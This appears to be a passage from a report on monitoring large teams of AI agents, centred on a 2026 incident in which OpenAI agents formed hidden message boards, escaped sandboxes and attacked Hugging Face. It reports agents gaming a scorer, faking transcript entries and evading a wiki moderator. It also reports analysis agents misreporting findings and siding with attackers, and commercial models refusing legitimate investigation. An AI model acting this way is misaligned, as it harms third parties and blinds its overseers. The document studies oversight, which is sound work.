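Later in September OpenAI proposed making monitoring part of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Regulators and engineers use such arguments in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because new abilities can make a model behave in ways that are hard to predict.

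The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three measures that concern monitoring. A live monitor should catch nearly all misaligned actions, page a person and automatically pause the run. Developers should store transcripts where nobody, including an agent trying to hide its actions, can alter them afterwards. The programs that grade a model in training should not see its chain of thought. If they did, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well but gives a monitor no useful information.

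These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, where agents run shops and write companies' software. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi isn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would be far better than current practice. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

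OpenAI has also proposed that developers agree on thresholds that none of them would cross without showing that their safeguards work. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not set a passing score, and choosing one will be difficult if each new model is harder to monitor than the last.

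### What usage clusters leave out

An operator can also look for patterns across many records without judging each one. Anthropic does this with a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio*. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each, such as what task the user is working on. A program groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. Researchers receive the descriptions and counts but never the conversations, and they can review a very large volume of activity in an afternoon.

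To protect privacy, the system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. In its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations for each study, according to its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). If the minimum were 50 conversations, a behaviour would have to occur in at least one conversation in 5,000 to appear at all. Misbehaviour in one conversation in 100,000 would probably turn up two or three times in the sample, and the system would drop it before the researchers saw it.

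The minimum number of customers per cluster, which Anthropic also applied in its study of tool calls, is an even bigger obstacle to monitoring agent teams. The kitchenware shop's agents all belong to one customer, so they could make 50,400 very strange tool calls in a week without producing a cluster that anyone sees.

Anthropic is about to raise these minimums substantially. It asked specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify people from the clusters. They couldn't, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, which the higher minimums are meant to prevent. The change will improve privacy but hide more rare behaviour. Anthropic also withholds descriptions of how users got around its safeguards when it shares results with outside researchers, although it shares most of its findings about what those users were attempting.

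An investigator can sometimes infer a hidden category by subtraction. If the system reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, the remaining one must have shown high frustration. The investigator would then know that a rare case existed, but nothing else about it.

The descriptions can also overstate problems. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even in ordinary conversations. The instructions for writing descriptions also slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to have a separate classifier pick out the relevant conversations first. Without such precautions, the same set of clusters can overstate common problems and omit rare ones.

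Clusters are a research tool, and nobody should expect them to catch incidents. OpenAI describes a method better suited to rare failures, in which a reasoning model searches real conversations for signs in the user's reactions that something went wrong, even if the user hasn't noticed. Because the method depends on user reactions, it has very little evidence to use when agents spend a week mostly talking to each other.

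### Following the links between agents

None of this helps much with harm that is visible only when someone compares several agents' trajectories. The UK AI Security Institute has built a tool that is a first step towards this comparison. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) turns the record of a long run into a report with a common timeline, where a reviewer can go from any label or event to the underlying passage.

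The demonstration covers a single research project. Claude Opus 4.7 received a question from an unpublished machine learning paper and had to write its own paper. It launched subagents 79 times, and the run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from subagents. At the skimming pace assumed for the fleet of 30,000 agents, a person would need about 72 hours to read them all.

Some of Transect's scanners are ordinary programs that extract recorded facts, such as when a subagent started or how many tokens it used. Others are language models that classify what the agent was doing. In this run, the language models labelled only two of the orchestrator's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. Writing and reviewing the manuscript took about three quarters of the newly produced tokens, so the agents apparently spent most of their effort polishing a paper that contained few ideas.

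But Pilditch and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these labels. Each output gets one main label, so the scanner may overlook a hypothesis that the agent formed while doing something else. The label for a subagent describes what the orchestrator asked it to do, which may differ from what it did. The judging model classified every output five times and gave the same answer each time for 82% of them. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but they could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake five times. Checking their accuracy would require labels from human experts.

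To trace cooperation, a program linked each agent's reads of a shared file to earlier changes that other agents had made to it. It found 922 links among 131 agent sessions. Those sessions form 8,515 pairs, so at most 11% of the pairs had a recorded link. This supports the argument that a monitor can ignore most pairs of agents, though the true share of linked pairs is higher because the analysis left out direct messages and some commands.

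Finding out what the links were for was much harder. Fixed rules classified 150 of them and the judging model another 214, which left 558, or 61%, unclear. Also, the fact that an agent opened a file doesn't show that it used the file. Pilditch and colleagues think more complete logs would help, by recording which version of a file an agent read and what each subagent reported back. Part of the failure was therefore due to what the software recorded, which developers can fix.

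OpenAI's experience removes one reason to believe the strong version of the claim, since a machine can evidently read nearly every trajectory at a cost the company is willing to pay. It doesn't show that a machine can judge the trajectories together. In press accounts, OpenAI's investigating agent reads across the context windows of one agent. Network logs might reveal contact between agents, but the replay of the Hugging Face attack doesn't test this well, because the alert followed the agents' escape from their sandbox, which a single agent's trajectory could have revealed.

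OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach agents they should be isolated from, to find and close such channels. This reduces the number of links a monitor has to follow between agents that shouldn't be communicating. It doesn't help with the kitchenware shop, where the agents have to communicate to do their jobs and the overselling grew out of legitimate work.

Transect follows that legitimate kind of link, but the case study describes one finished run and doesn't test whether anyone could find a harm in it. A fair test would spread a known harm across a few of the 131 sessions, leave a second run clean for comparison, and count how often reviewers with the report could identify the run containing the harm.

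## Incidents in which many agents acted together

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they found each other and formed a team. Investigators had to reconstruct the team's actions from a record far too long for them to read. The two main accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), to which a researcher from Redwood contributed.

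### A message board nobody planned

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit known flaws in software, with tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all fetched software packages from one internal service. On 8 July, some agents discovered they could use this service to leave each other messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

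Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be done. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. The agents therefore looked for a way to cheat the scoring program, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program worked. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but they believed the scoring program would check their transcripts and disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

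The team was fairly well organised. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of its assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen trajectories contained work that traced back to it. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, but conflicts still occurred.

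Some agents also gave up their own chances of success to help the group. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. Several of these agents crashed. Anyone monitoring only test results would have mistaken this for ordinary failure.

On 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another confirmed it. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects to help. Before the attack, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in.

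### Two months of warnings

The July board wasn't the first. OpenAI's staff had several chances to discover what the agents were doing, and took some of them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first message to other agents on the internal service |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alarm leads responders to a message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
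| 5 July | A second alarm follows an outage caused by the agents' traffic; OpenAI takes the service offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A third alarm at OpenAI concerns activity against its own systems |
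| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |

Responders at OpenAI therefore knew two weeks before the attack that agents were using a message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the communication was, even after the second alarm. The engineers fixed the security holes they had found and restarted the tests, but the agents soon found another way to leave messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

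All three alarms came from tools that watch computer systems for signs such as unusual network traffic. No monitor was reading these agents' reasoning, because OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover these tests. The reasoning would have been easy to interpret. For example, one agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board.

Hugging Face was faster. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the language models it uses to sort through security alerts flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. The company locked the agents out two days after they first got in. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Schneier (2026) quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. A person skimming those at ten seconds each would need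 about 49 hours.

Commercial models refused to help with the analysis because their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face had to run an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. A firm that plans to use a model to investigate its agents should probably check beforehand that the model will analyze evidence of an attack.

But Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents these were, and OpenAI, which had the transcripts, didn't know about the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI told the public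 the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, they totaled 6.5 billion. At the skimming pace assumed for the fleet of 30,000 agents, one person would need 36,000 hours, or about 18 working years, to skim them all.

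The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do nearly all the reading, and these agents often managed subagents. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough to read 6.5 billion tokens in about 16 minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Reading the 6.5 billion tokens once would cost $6,500 at the worked example's price of a dollar per million. Much of the difference presumably comes from asking many questions about the same transcripts, though the model may also cost more per token than in the example.

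The analysis agents could read everything, but the investigators couldn't fully trust their reports. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Some took the side of the agents they were studying. One described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. A second agent, asked to review the case, argued that the first may have overstated the problem because other agents on the board had approved the change.

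The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could check properly. The investigators read selected passages and often had to accept the agents' account of the rest. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied, especially as about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as they did. It thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but could not have done the work in the days available.

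The record also had gaps. The investigators took 100 random messages, looked for the action that had sent each one, and estimated from this that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, and some messages had gone through other channels. The storage area that held the board also contained 18.8 million entries that didn't look like messages. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher checked only a sample of these.

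At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, also show a command or result that differs from what happened, because agents had learned to fake these entries. All the fakes METR found were obvious small tests, but its classifier missed some, including one by the agent that founded the board. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different runs or logs, but METR found its examples in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. A monitor also needs records that the agents can't write or edit, as in the case of HurumoAI's invented progress reports.

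OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to METR, the agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Neither period includes the first boards in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). David Krueger of the University of Montreal added that groups such as METR depend on the companies for access. METR acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stands by the report's conclusions. METR says in The Decoder that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In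 six days, the investigators established how the agents cooperated, but they did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

While OpenAI was dealing with the first message boards on its own systems, agents were building another on DseWiki, a quiet German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Agents made their first successful edit there on 24 May, according to tbreak, and activity rose sharply in June as they began to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

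Outside researchers discovered this in late August while searching the web for traces of agents, and Reuters first reported it in early September. The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The number of agents may be lower than the number of names, since one agent can use several.

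Accounts differ on what the agents were supposed to be doing. According to Ars Technica, it was probably a test of hacking ability, but Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes a test of web research. One of the agents' pages had "construction wage" in its title, which fits web research better.

Business Today (2026) reports that the wiki's moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand. When the agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ". In late June, after a week with thousands of edits, the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day. One person could not keep up with this much activity, but temporarily blocking edits from new accounts would probably have helped more than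 adding a second moderator.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The researchers found that the edits stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI's web addresses, which suggests somebody there had noticed and stopped the agents. OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The company said the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised a framework of its own.

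In the Australian case, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The agent's developer learned of this in August, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September.

| Case | Agents got in | Affected party noticed | Developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | 20 July |
| German wiki | 24 May | 2 June, as spam | Date disputed |
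| Medicare portal | 18 June | Told on 10 September | August |

The Medicare delay has two parts. The developer didn't know about the access for at least six weeks, and then knew for between ten and forty days before the government did. Better monitoring could shorten the first part, but the second depends on people deciding to pass the information on.

Nolan reports that no American law requires OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the wiki. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it in time.

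### Wider monitoring and two pauses

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. It also extended its monitoring to training and testing. When OpenAI replayed the attack, the extended monitoring system raised an alert well before the break-in.

On 27 June, people investigated an alarm, found the message board and let the test continue, so faster alerts alone would not have fixed the problem. OpenAI's other changes address it more directly. Unauthorised contact between agents will become a reason to escalate an alarm, and a written protocol will specify who can pause the work. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every test of a given kind across the company, and to end a test automatically if the people paged don't respond. The automatic stop may matter most at night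 and on weekends; the attack on Hugging Face took place from a Saturday to a Monday.

OpenAI has also paused training more broadly. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The August pause has ended. OpenAI said it would end the September pause only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

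A pause reduces the number of agents to what the existing monitors can handle, while most other remedies are meant to help the monitors keep up. It is expensive and works only while it lasts, but it gives a company time to close gaps in monitoring before agents find them again.

### How much of this was a problem of volume

The Hugging Face attack, in which 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages, suggests that people can monitor large teams at least well enough to notice that something is wrong. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 plain messages, which one person could have read in just over three hours at ten seconds each. At the same rate, reading all 63,000 or so plain messages would have taken 175 hours, about a month's work for one person.

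Reading a random 1% of the agents' trajectories would have worked too. That sample would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one of the 700 attackers, by the formula used earlier for sampling actions. A monitor also did not need to compare the roughly 719,000 possible pairs among the 1,200 agents, because nearly all the important messages were in one place. The agents' heavy traffic even helped OpenAI once, by causing the outage that led to the second alarm.

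The main failures before the attack were therefore that OpenAI wasn't reading these agents' reasoning, that supposedly separate agents shared a service, and that staff who found the message board let the test continue. On the wiki, the moderator couldn't keep up with the volume, but the agents should never have been able to write there. In both the wiki and Medicare cases, slow disclosure kept outsiders from learning what had happened.

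The scale of the test still contributed indirectly. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, only one had to think of leaving a message where others would find it. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Longer runs and more agents therefore increased both the amount monitors had to read and the chance that agents would form an unplanned team.

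Volume became a serious obstacle in the investigation, when METR had to explain who had organised what, and why, rather than just notice the attack. This supports the weak version of the claim, that people can't read everything. It is a poor test of the strong version, because many single trajectories openly discussed the board and the attack, so a monitor could have detected the harm without judging the agents' activity together. A monitor would not have had such open evidence in the kitchenware shop, where no agent did anything obviously wrong.

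### How common such incidents are

The known cases are a minimum, because volunteers can't detect agents that coordinate entirely inside one company's systems. Hugging Face discovered one case because the agents broke into its systems, and volunteers found another because a wiki keeps a public history of its edits. Fortune later reported twelve more websites with traces of agents that seem to be OpenAI's, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says volunteers keep finding others. Each discovery encourages more people to search, so a rising count doesn't show that the behaviour is becoming more common.

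The cases are probably not independent either. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was partly trained while agents could use the earlier message boards, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of contact. One fault in training could therefore have produced several of the known incidents. But METR mentions reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards, so the problem isn't confined to one company.

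The participation rate in July doesn't apply to ordinary use. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, 4% of them joined the board, but these agents had many impossible tasks, very large budgets and reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents on the same test were over a hundred times less likely to break into other systems when they had the instructions and software that customers get. A business that uses agents to answer mail should expect a much lower participation rate, though nobody has published a figure for that kind of use.

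OpenAI has better evidence in its own records. It searched the reasoning from millions of past runs for misbehaviour, whether or not anyone had complained. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised contact between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI chose this run because of its connection to the attack, so it isn't typical. If OpenAI did the same search on a random sample of all runs and published how many runs it searched and how many cases it found, outsiders would have their first real estimate of how often agents do this.

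## Forecasts of agent numbers and the monitoring they need

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face. Several companies and forecasters expect far more agents per person within a few years, and monitoring that is adequate in 2026 may not be adequate by then. Most of their forecasts describe what AI will be able to do or how much work it will take over, so estimating the amount of activity from them requires extra assumptions.

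### A hundred people doing the work of 100,000

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the first, AI stops improving, but a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of 1,000 people because each employee directs "a pyramid of agents". In the second, AI developers automate much of their own work while people choose the research and judge the results, and 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks the second is the most likely on present evidence, but gives no date.

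If one person directs the work of 100, an eight-hour day leaves 4.8 minutes for each. With 1,000, it leaves 29 seconds, about enough to skim three actions. Agents often work faster than people, so they might finish in fewer hours, but that wouldn't reduce the number of actions to check.

Anthropic's staff are a long way from each doing the work of 100 people. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an estimate of 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Even if the fourfold estimate is right, each person's output would have to grow another 25-fold to reach that level.

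The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had predicted that AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target and was making strong progress towards the second. This is modest support for the forecast, since OpenAI set the target, defined "intern" and took the measurements.

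The intern carries out well-defined tasks, whereas the automated researcher could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI still intends people to supervise the 2028 system, but they would first have to find out what it is supposed to be doing, which they would already know if they had set the question themselves.

A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives roughly the same year. Todd wrote in spring 2026 that its default version put "takeoff" about two years away. Takeoff here means the start of a rapid feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. That forecast uses the median parameters of one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, and other parameters would give other dates.

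Todd also forecast that Claude Mythos Preview would have an 80% time horizon of around six hours. Naam later read METR's chart as showing about four. If horizons double every four months, Todd was only about ten weeks too optimistic.

### The one-person billion-dollar company

Another forecast is close to its deadline. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear in 2026, as Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Anthropic's CEO Says The First Billion Dollar Company* reported. SUCCESS's *The Neurological Edge* (2026) adds that he put the odds at 70 to 80%. A year later he said the prediction was "on track", according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic CEO says first one-person £740 million AI company could emerge*.

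Exame's *Startups de uma pessoa só* (2026), a Brazilian article from October, reports the industry's view that the prediction was right in direction but has not yet literally come true. The companies people mention most often all fall short of it in some way.

| Company | People | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Base44 | One at first, eight by the time of its sale | Sold for $80 million |
| Midjourney | About 107 | About $500 million in annual revenue |
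| Cursor | Between 50 and 300 | Over $2 billion in annualised revenue |
| Medvi | Two | $401 million in revenue in its first full year |

Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, comes closest. Frey (2026), in *The One-Person Empire*, says Medvi settles the debate and expects it to bring in $1.8 billion in revenue in 2026. The Decoder's *Telehealth startup Medvi generated billions in revenue with AI-powered fake advertising* treats that revenue as already earned. But revenue isn't the same as a company's value, and at the 16.2% profit margin Frey gives, $401 million in revenue leaves about $65 million in profit. Medvi also has two people, and that count excludes most of the people who do the work, because other companies prescribe and supply the drugs.

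Medvi is more useful as a case about monitoring. Futurism's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* reports that the company's website showed AI-generated pictures of invented patients. The American drug regulator also sent Medvi a warning letter about misleading claims on a site that carried Medvi's brand. The founder says the site belonged to an outside marketing agency, which removed the material when Medvi asked. If so, two people had lost track of what others were publishing in their company's name, and monitoring only Medvi's own AI activity wouldn't have helped.

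Smaller one-person companies are clearly multiplying. Hindustan Times' *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee* cites data from the payments company Stripe showing thousands of solo businesses with over $1 million in revenue. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number above $10 million nearly tripled. Amodei predicted a billion-dollar one-person company by the end of 2026. In November of that year, the headline of International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) was still about million-dollar companies, though a single funding round at a high enough valuation could still fulfil his prediction before the deadline.

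Ben Broca, one of the founders in the Hindustan Times article, has 10,000 paying customers and no employees. AI tools answer his emails, sign up subscribers and grant refunds. If each customer wrote once a week and each reply took one minute to check, he would need almost 24 hours a day to check them all. A business on track for $10 million a year may therefore already produce more than one person can read, so a billion-dollar valuation is a poor marker of when that happens.

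### How many agents the chips could run

Forecasters can also start from the available computing power. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks that AI can already do. They first estimated GPT-5's daily token output in two ways.

The first estimate is based on hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) for running its models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate is based on usage. About four billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each come to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for other customers' software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gives a median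 of 19 trillion tokens a day.

They then divided by the number of tokens that equal one person's working day, again in two ways.

| What counts as one person's working day | Tokens | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of human thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | About 80 million |
| What GPT-5 uses on METR tasks that take people eight hours in total | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

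Epoch AI, which published the work, gives a combined estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the second row, so the METR tasks seem to have influenced it more than the speed of human thought did. An older method, which divides computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives only about 100,000.

Other estimates differ just as widely. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world could support 6.8 million digital workers in early 2026. It assumes that each worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 a second throughout a 40-hour week. Todd estimates that the world could run about 100 million workers with GPT-5's abilities, with about ten on each H100. Milkweed's *Compute as People* equates half an hour on an H100 with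 an hour of expert labour, or two workers per chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. If all of it ran agents, it would support 40 million workers at Milkweed's rate and 200 million at Todd's.

Much of the disagreement is about how many tokens equal an hour of human work. This matters for wages but hardly at all for monitoring, because a monitor has to read the tokens whether or not they replace anyone's work. Each agent in the fleet of 30,000 produced 2.16 million tokens a day, so OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the output of about 8.8 million such agents running around the clock. Reading all of it at the same skimming pace would take 13 million people. At a dollar per million tokens, a model could read it once for $19 million a day.

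The monitoring load in 2025 was much smaller, because most of those tokens were ChatGPT's replies to people, who presumably read them. The calculation gives a rough upper limit on what agents could produce if they used all of the same hardware.

### What could slow the growth

Epoch AI notes that the number of AI chips can double in a year, as OpenAI's spending on computing roughly did between mid-2024 and mid-2025. If agent activity grows faster than that, the extra growth has to come from cheaper tokens or from agents using a larger share of the chips. There is room for both. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only around a tenth of the world's AI computing power, or slightly more. But Epoch AI argues that once the top developers hold most of that power, their growth will depend on total chip production. Companies are already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

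The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Users don't necessarily save money, because they move to better models and use them more. The investor Tunguz reads OpenAI's charts as showing that the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from $14 in late March to over $600 in mid-August. He is wrong to say that this 40-fold increase bought only three times the working hours, because the figure he relies on, 3.1, compares agents' hours in August with people's hours that month, not with agents' hours in March.

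The strongest financial doubts concern the developers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026. Its quarterly sales growth fell from 145% to 45%, though at 45% sales still double in under six months. The commitments could also increase activity, because a company that has to pay for the chips anyway has a strong reason to keep them busy, even at low prices.

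Power also limits how many AI workers can run. Anthropic's deal for a data centre in Memphis covers more than 220,000 processors and about 300 megawatts, according to Eastern Eye, or about 1.4 kilowatts per processor. If each processor ran ten workers, a billion workers would need 100 million processors and about 136 gigawatts, the output of well over a hundred large nuclear reactors. Better chips and smaller models would reduce the power needed, but probably not fast enough to run a billion such workers in the next couple of years.

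Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that in AI research, agents and experiments compete for the same chips, and experiments are the bottleneck. It concludes that a laboratory should use its chips for experiments and run no automated researchers until their ideas are better than those of the best people. But OpenAI's agents mostly write code, solve technical problems and watch training runs, which can help people get more out of the same chips. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any other month since January 2025, though OpenAI also had far more computing power by then.

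Agents may also stay weak at messy work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in forecasting. Naam is on the pessimistic side, estimating 80% horizons of minutes on real research tasks. If he is right, most of the growth will be in work like programming, where tests can do some of the checking, and the kitchenware shop will keep its human staff for longer. The owner might still hand the shop to agents that run it badly.

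Safety restrictions may slow growth less than people expect. When OpenAI tightened controls on GPT-6 Astra in August, computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59% within a week. Researchers switched to other models, and this made up for about 85% of the decline. Limiting one model may therefore shift activity to others and leave almost as much to monitor.

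### A projection for one researcher

If each agent-workday needed 15 minutes of a person's attention, an illustrative assumption, OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would mean about 47 minutes of supervision a day. This is already light supervision, since 15 minutes is only 3% of an agent-workday.

| Growth in agent-workdays | Mid-August 2026 | A year later | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
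| Doubling every four months | 3.1 (47 minutes) | 24.8 (6.2 hours) | 83 (21 hours) |
| Doubling every year | 3.1 (47 minutes) | 6.2 (93 minutes) | 9.3 (2.3 hours) |

Supervision is a nuisance with the slower growth, but with the faster growth it takes up most of the working day within a year and is impossible by OpenAI's target date. The slower estimate may be too low for heavy users, some of whom had already passed its one-year figure. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of the company's daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, or 7.5 agent-workdays.

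No source establishes a doubling time for agents' running time. The four-month figure in the table comes from time horizons, which are a different quantity. OpenAI has published only that it had fewer than one agent-workday per researcher before June and 3.1 in mid-August. Growth at that rate would produce about 700 agent-workdays per researcher a year later, but two data points are too few for a reliable forecast.

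In the faster case, cost might limit growth before attention does. Agents in one of Anthropic's experiments worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $180 per eight-hour agent-workday. At that price, 24.8 agent-workdays would cost nearly $4,500 per researcher per day. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers already use more than that, but few companies could afford to.

In the faster case, supervision time also limits growth. If each agent needs 15 minutes of attention, a researcher who already spends six hours a day supervising agents has little time to give them new work, and more agents will sit idle. Activity can keep doubling only if people give each agent less attention or machines take over some of the supervision.

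### The assumption that matters most

The projection multiplies three quantities:

attention = agent-workdays × minutes for each × share that people must review

The table sets the last one to 1. Cutting the minutes from 15 to 7.5 delays the problem by one doubling, or four months in the faster case and a year in the slower one. Having machines handle 90% of the reviewing delays it by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months in the faster case and just over three years in the slower one. To hold attention at 47 minutes in the faster case, people's share of the reviewing would have to fall to an eighth after one year and a 64th after two.

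Firms know little about how much time people spend working with agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated this time for Claude Code from the messages people typed, but it covered only seven of METR's technical staff in a single month. The method also has trouble when one agent starts another, which is forecast to become more common, because the messages between agents can look as if a person typed them.

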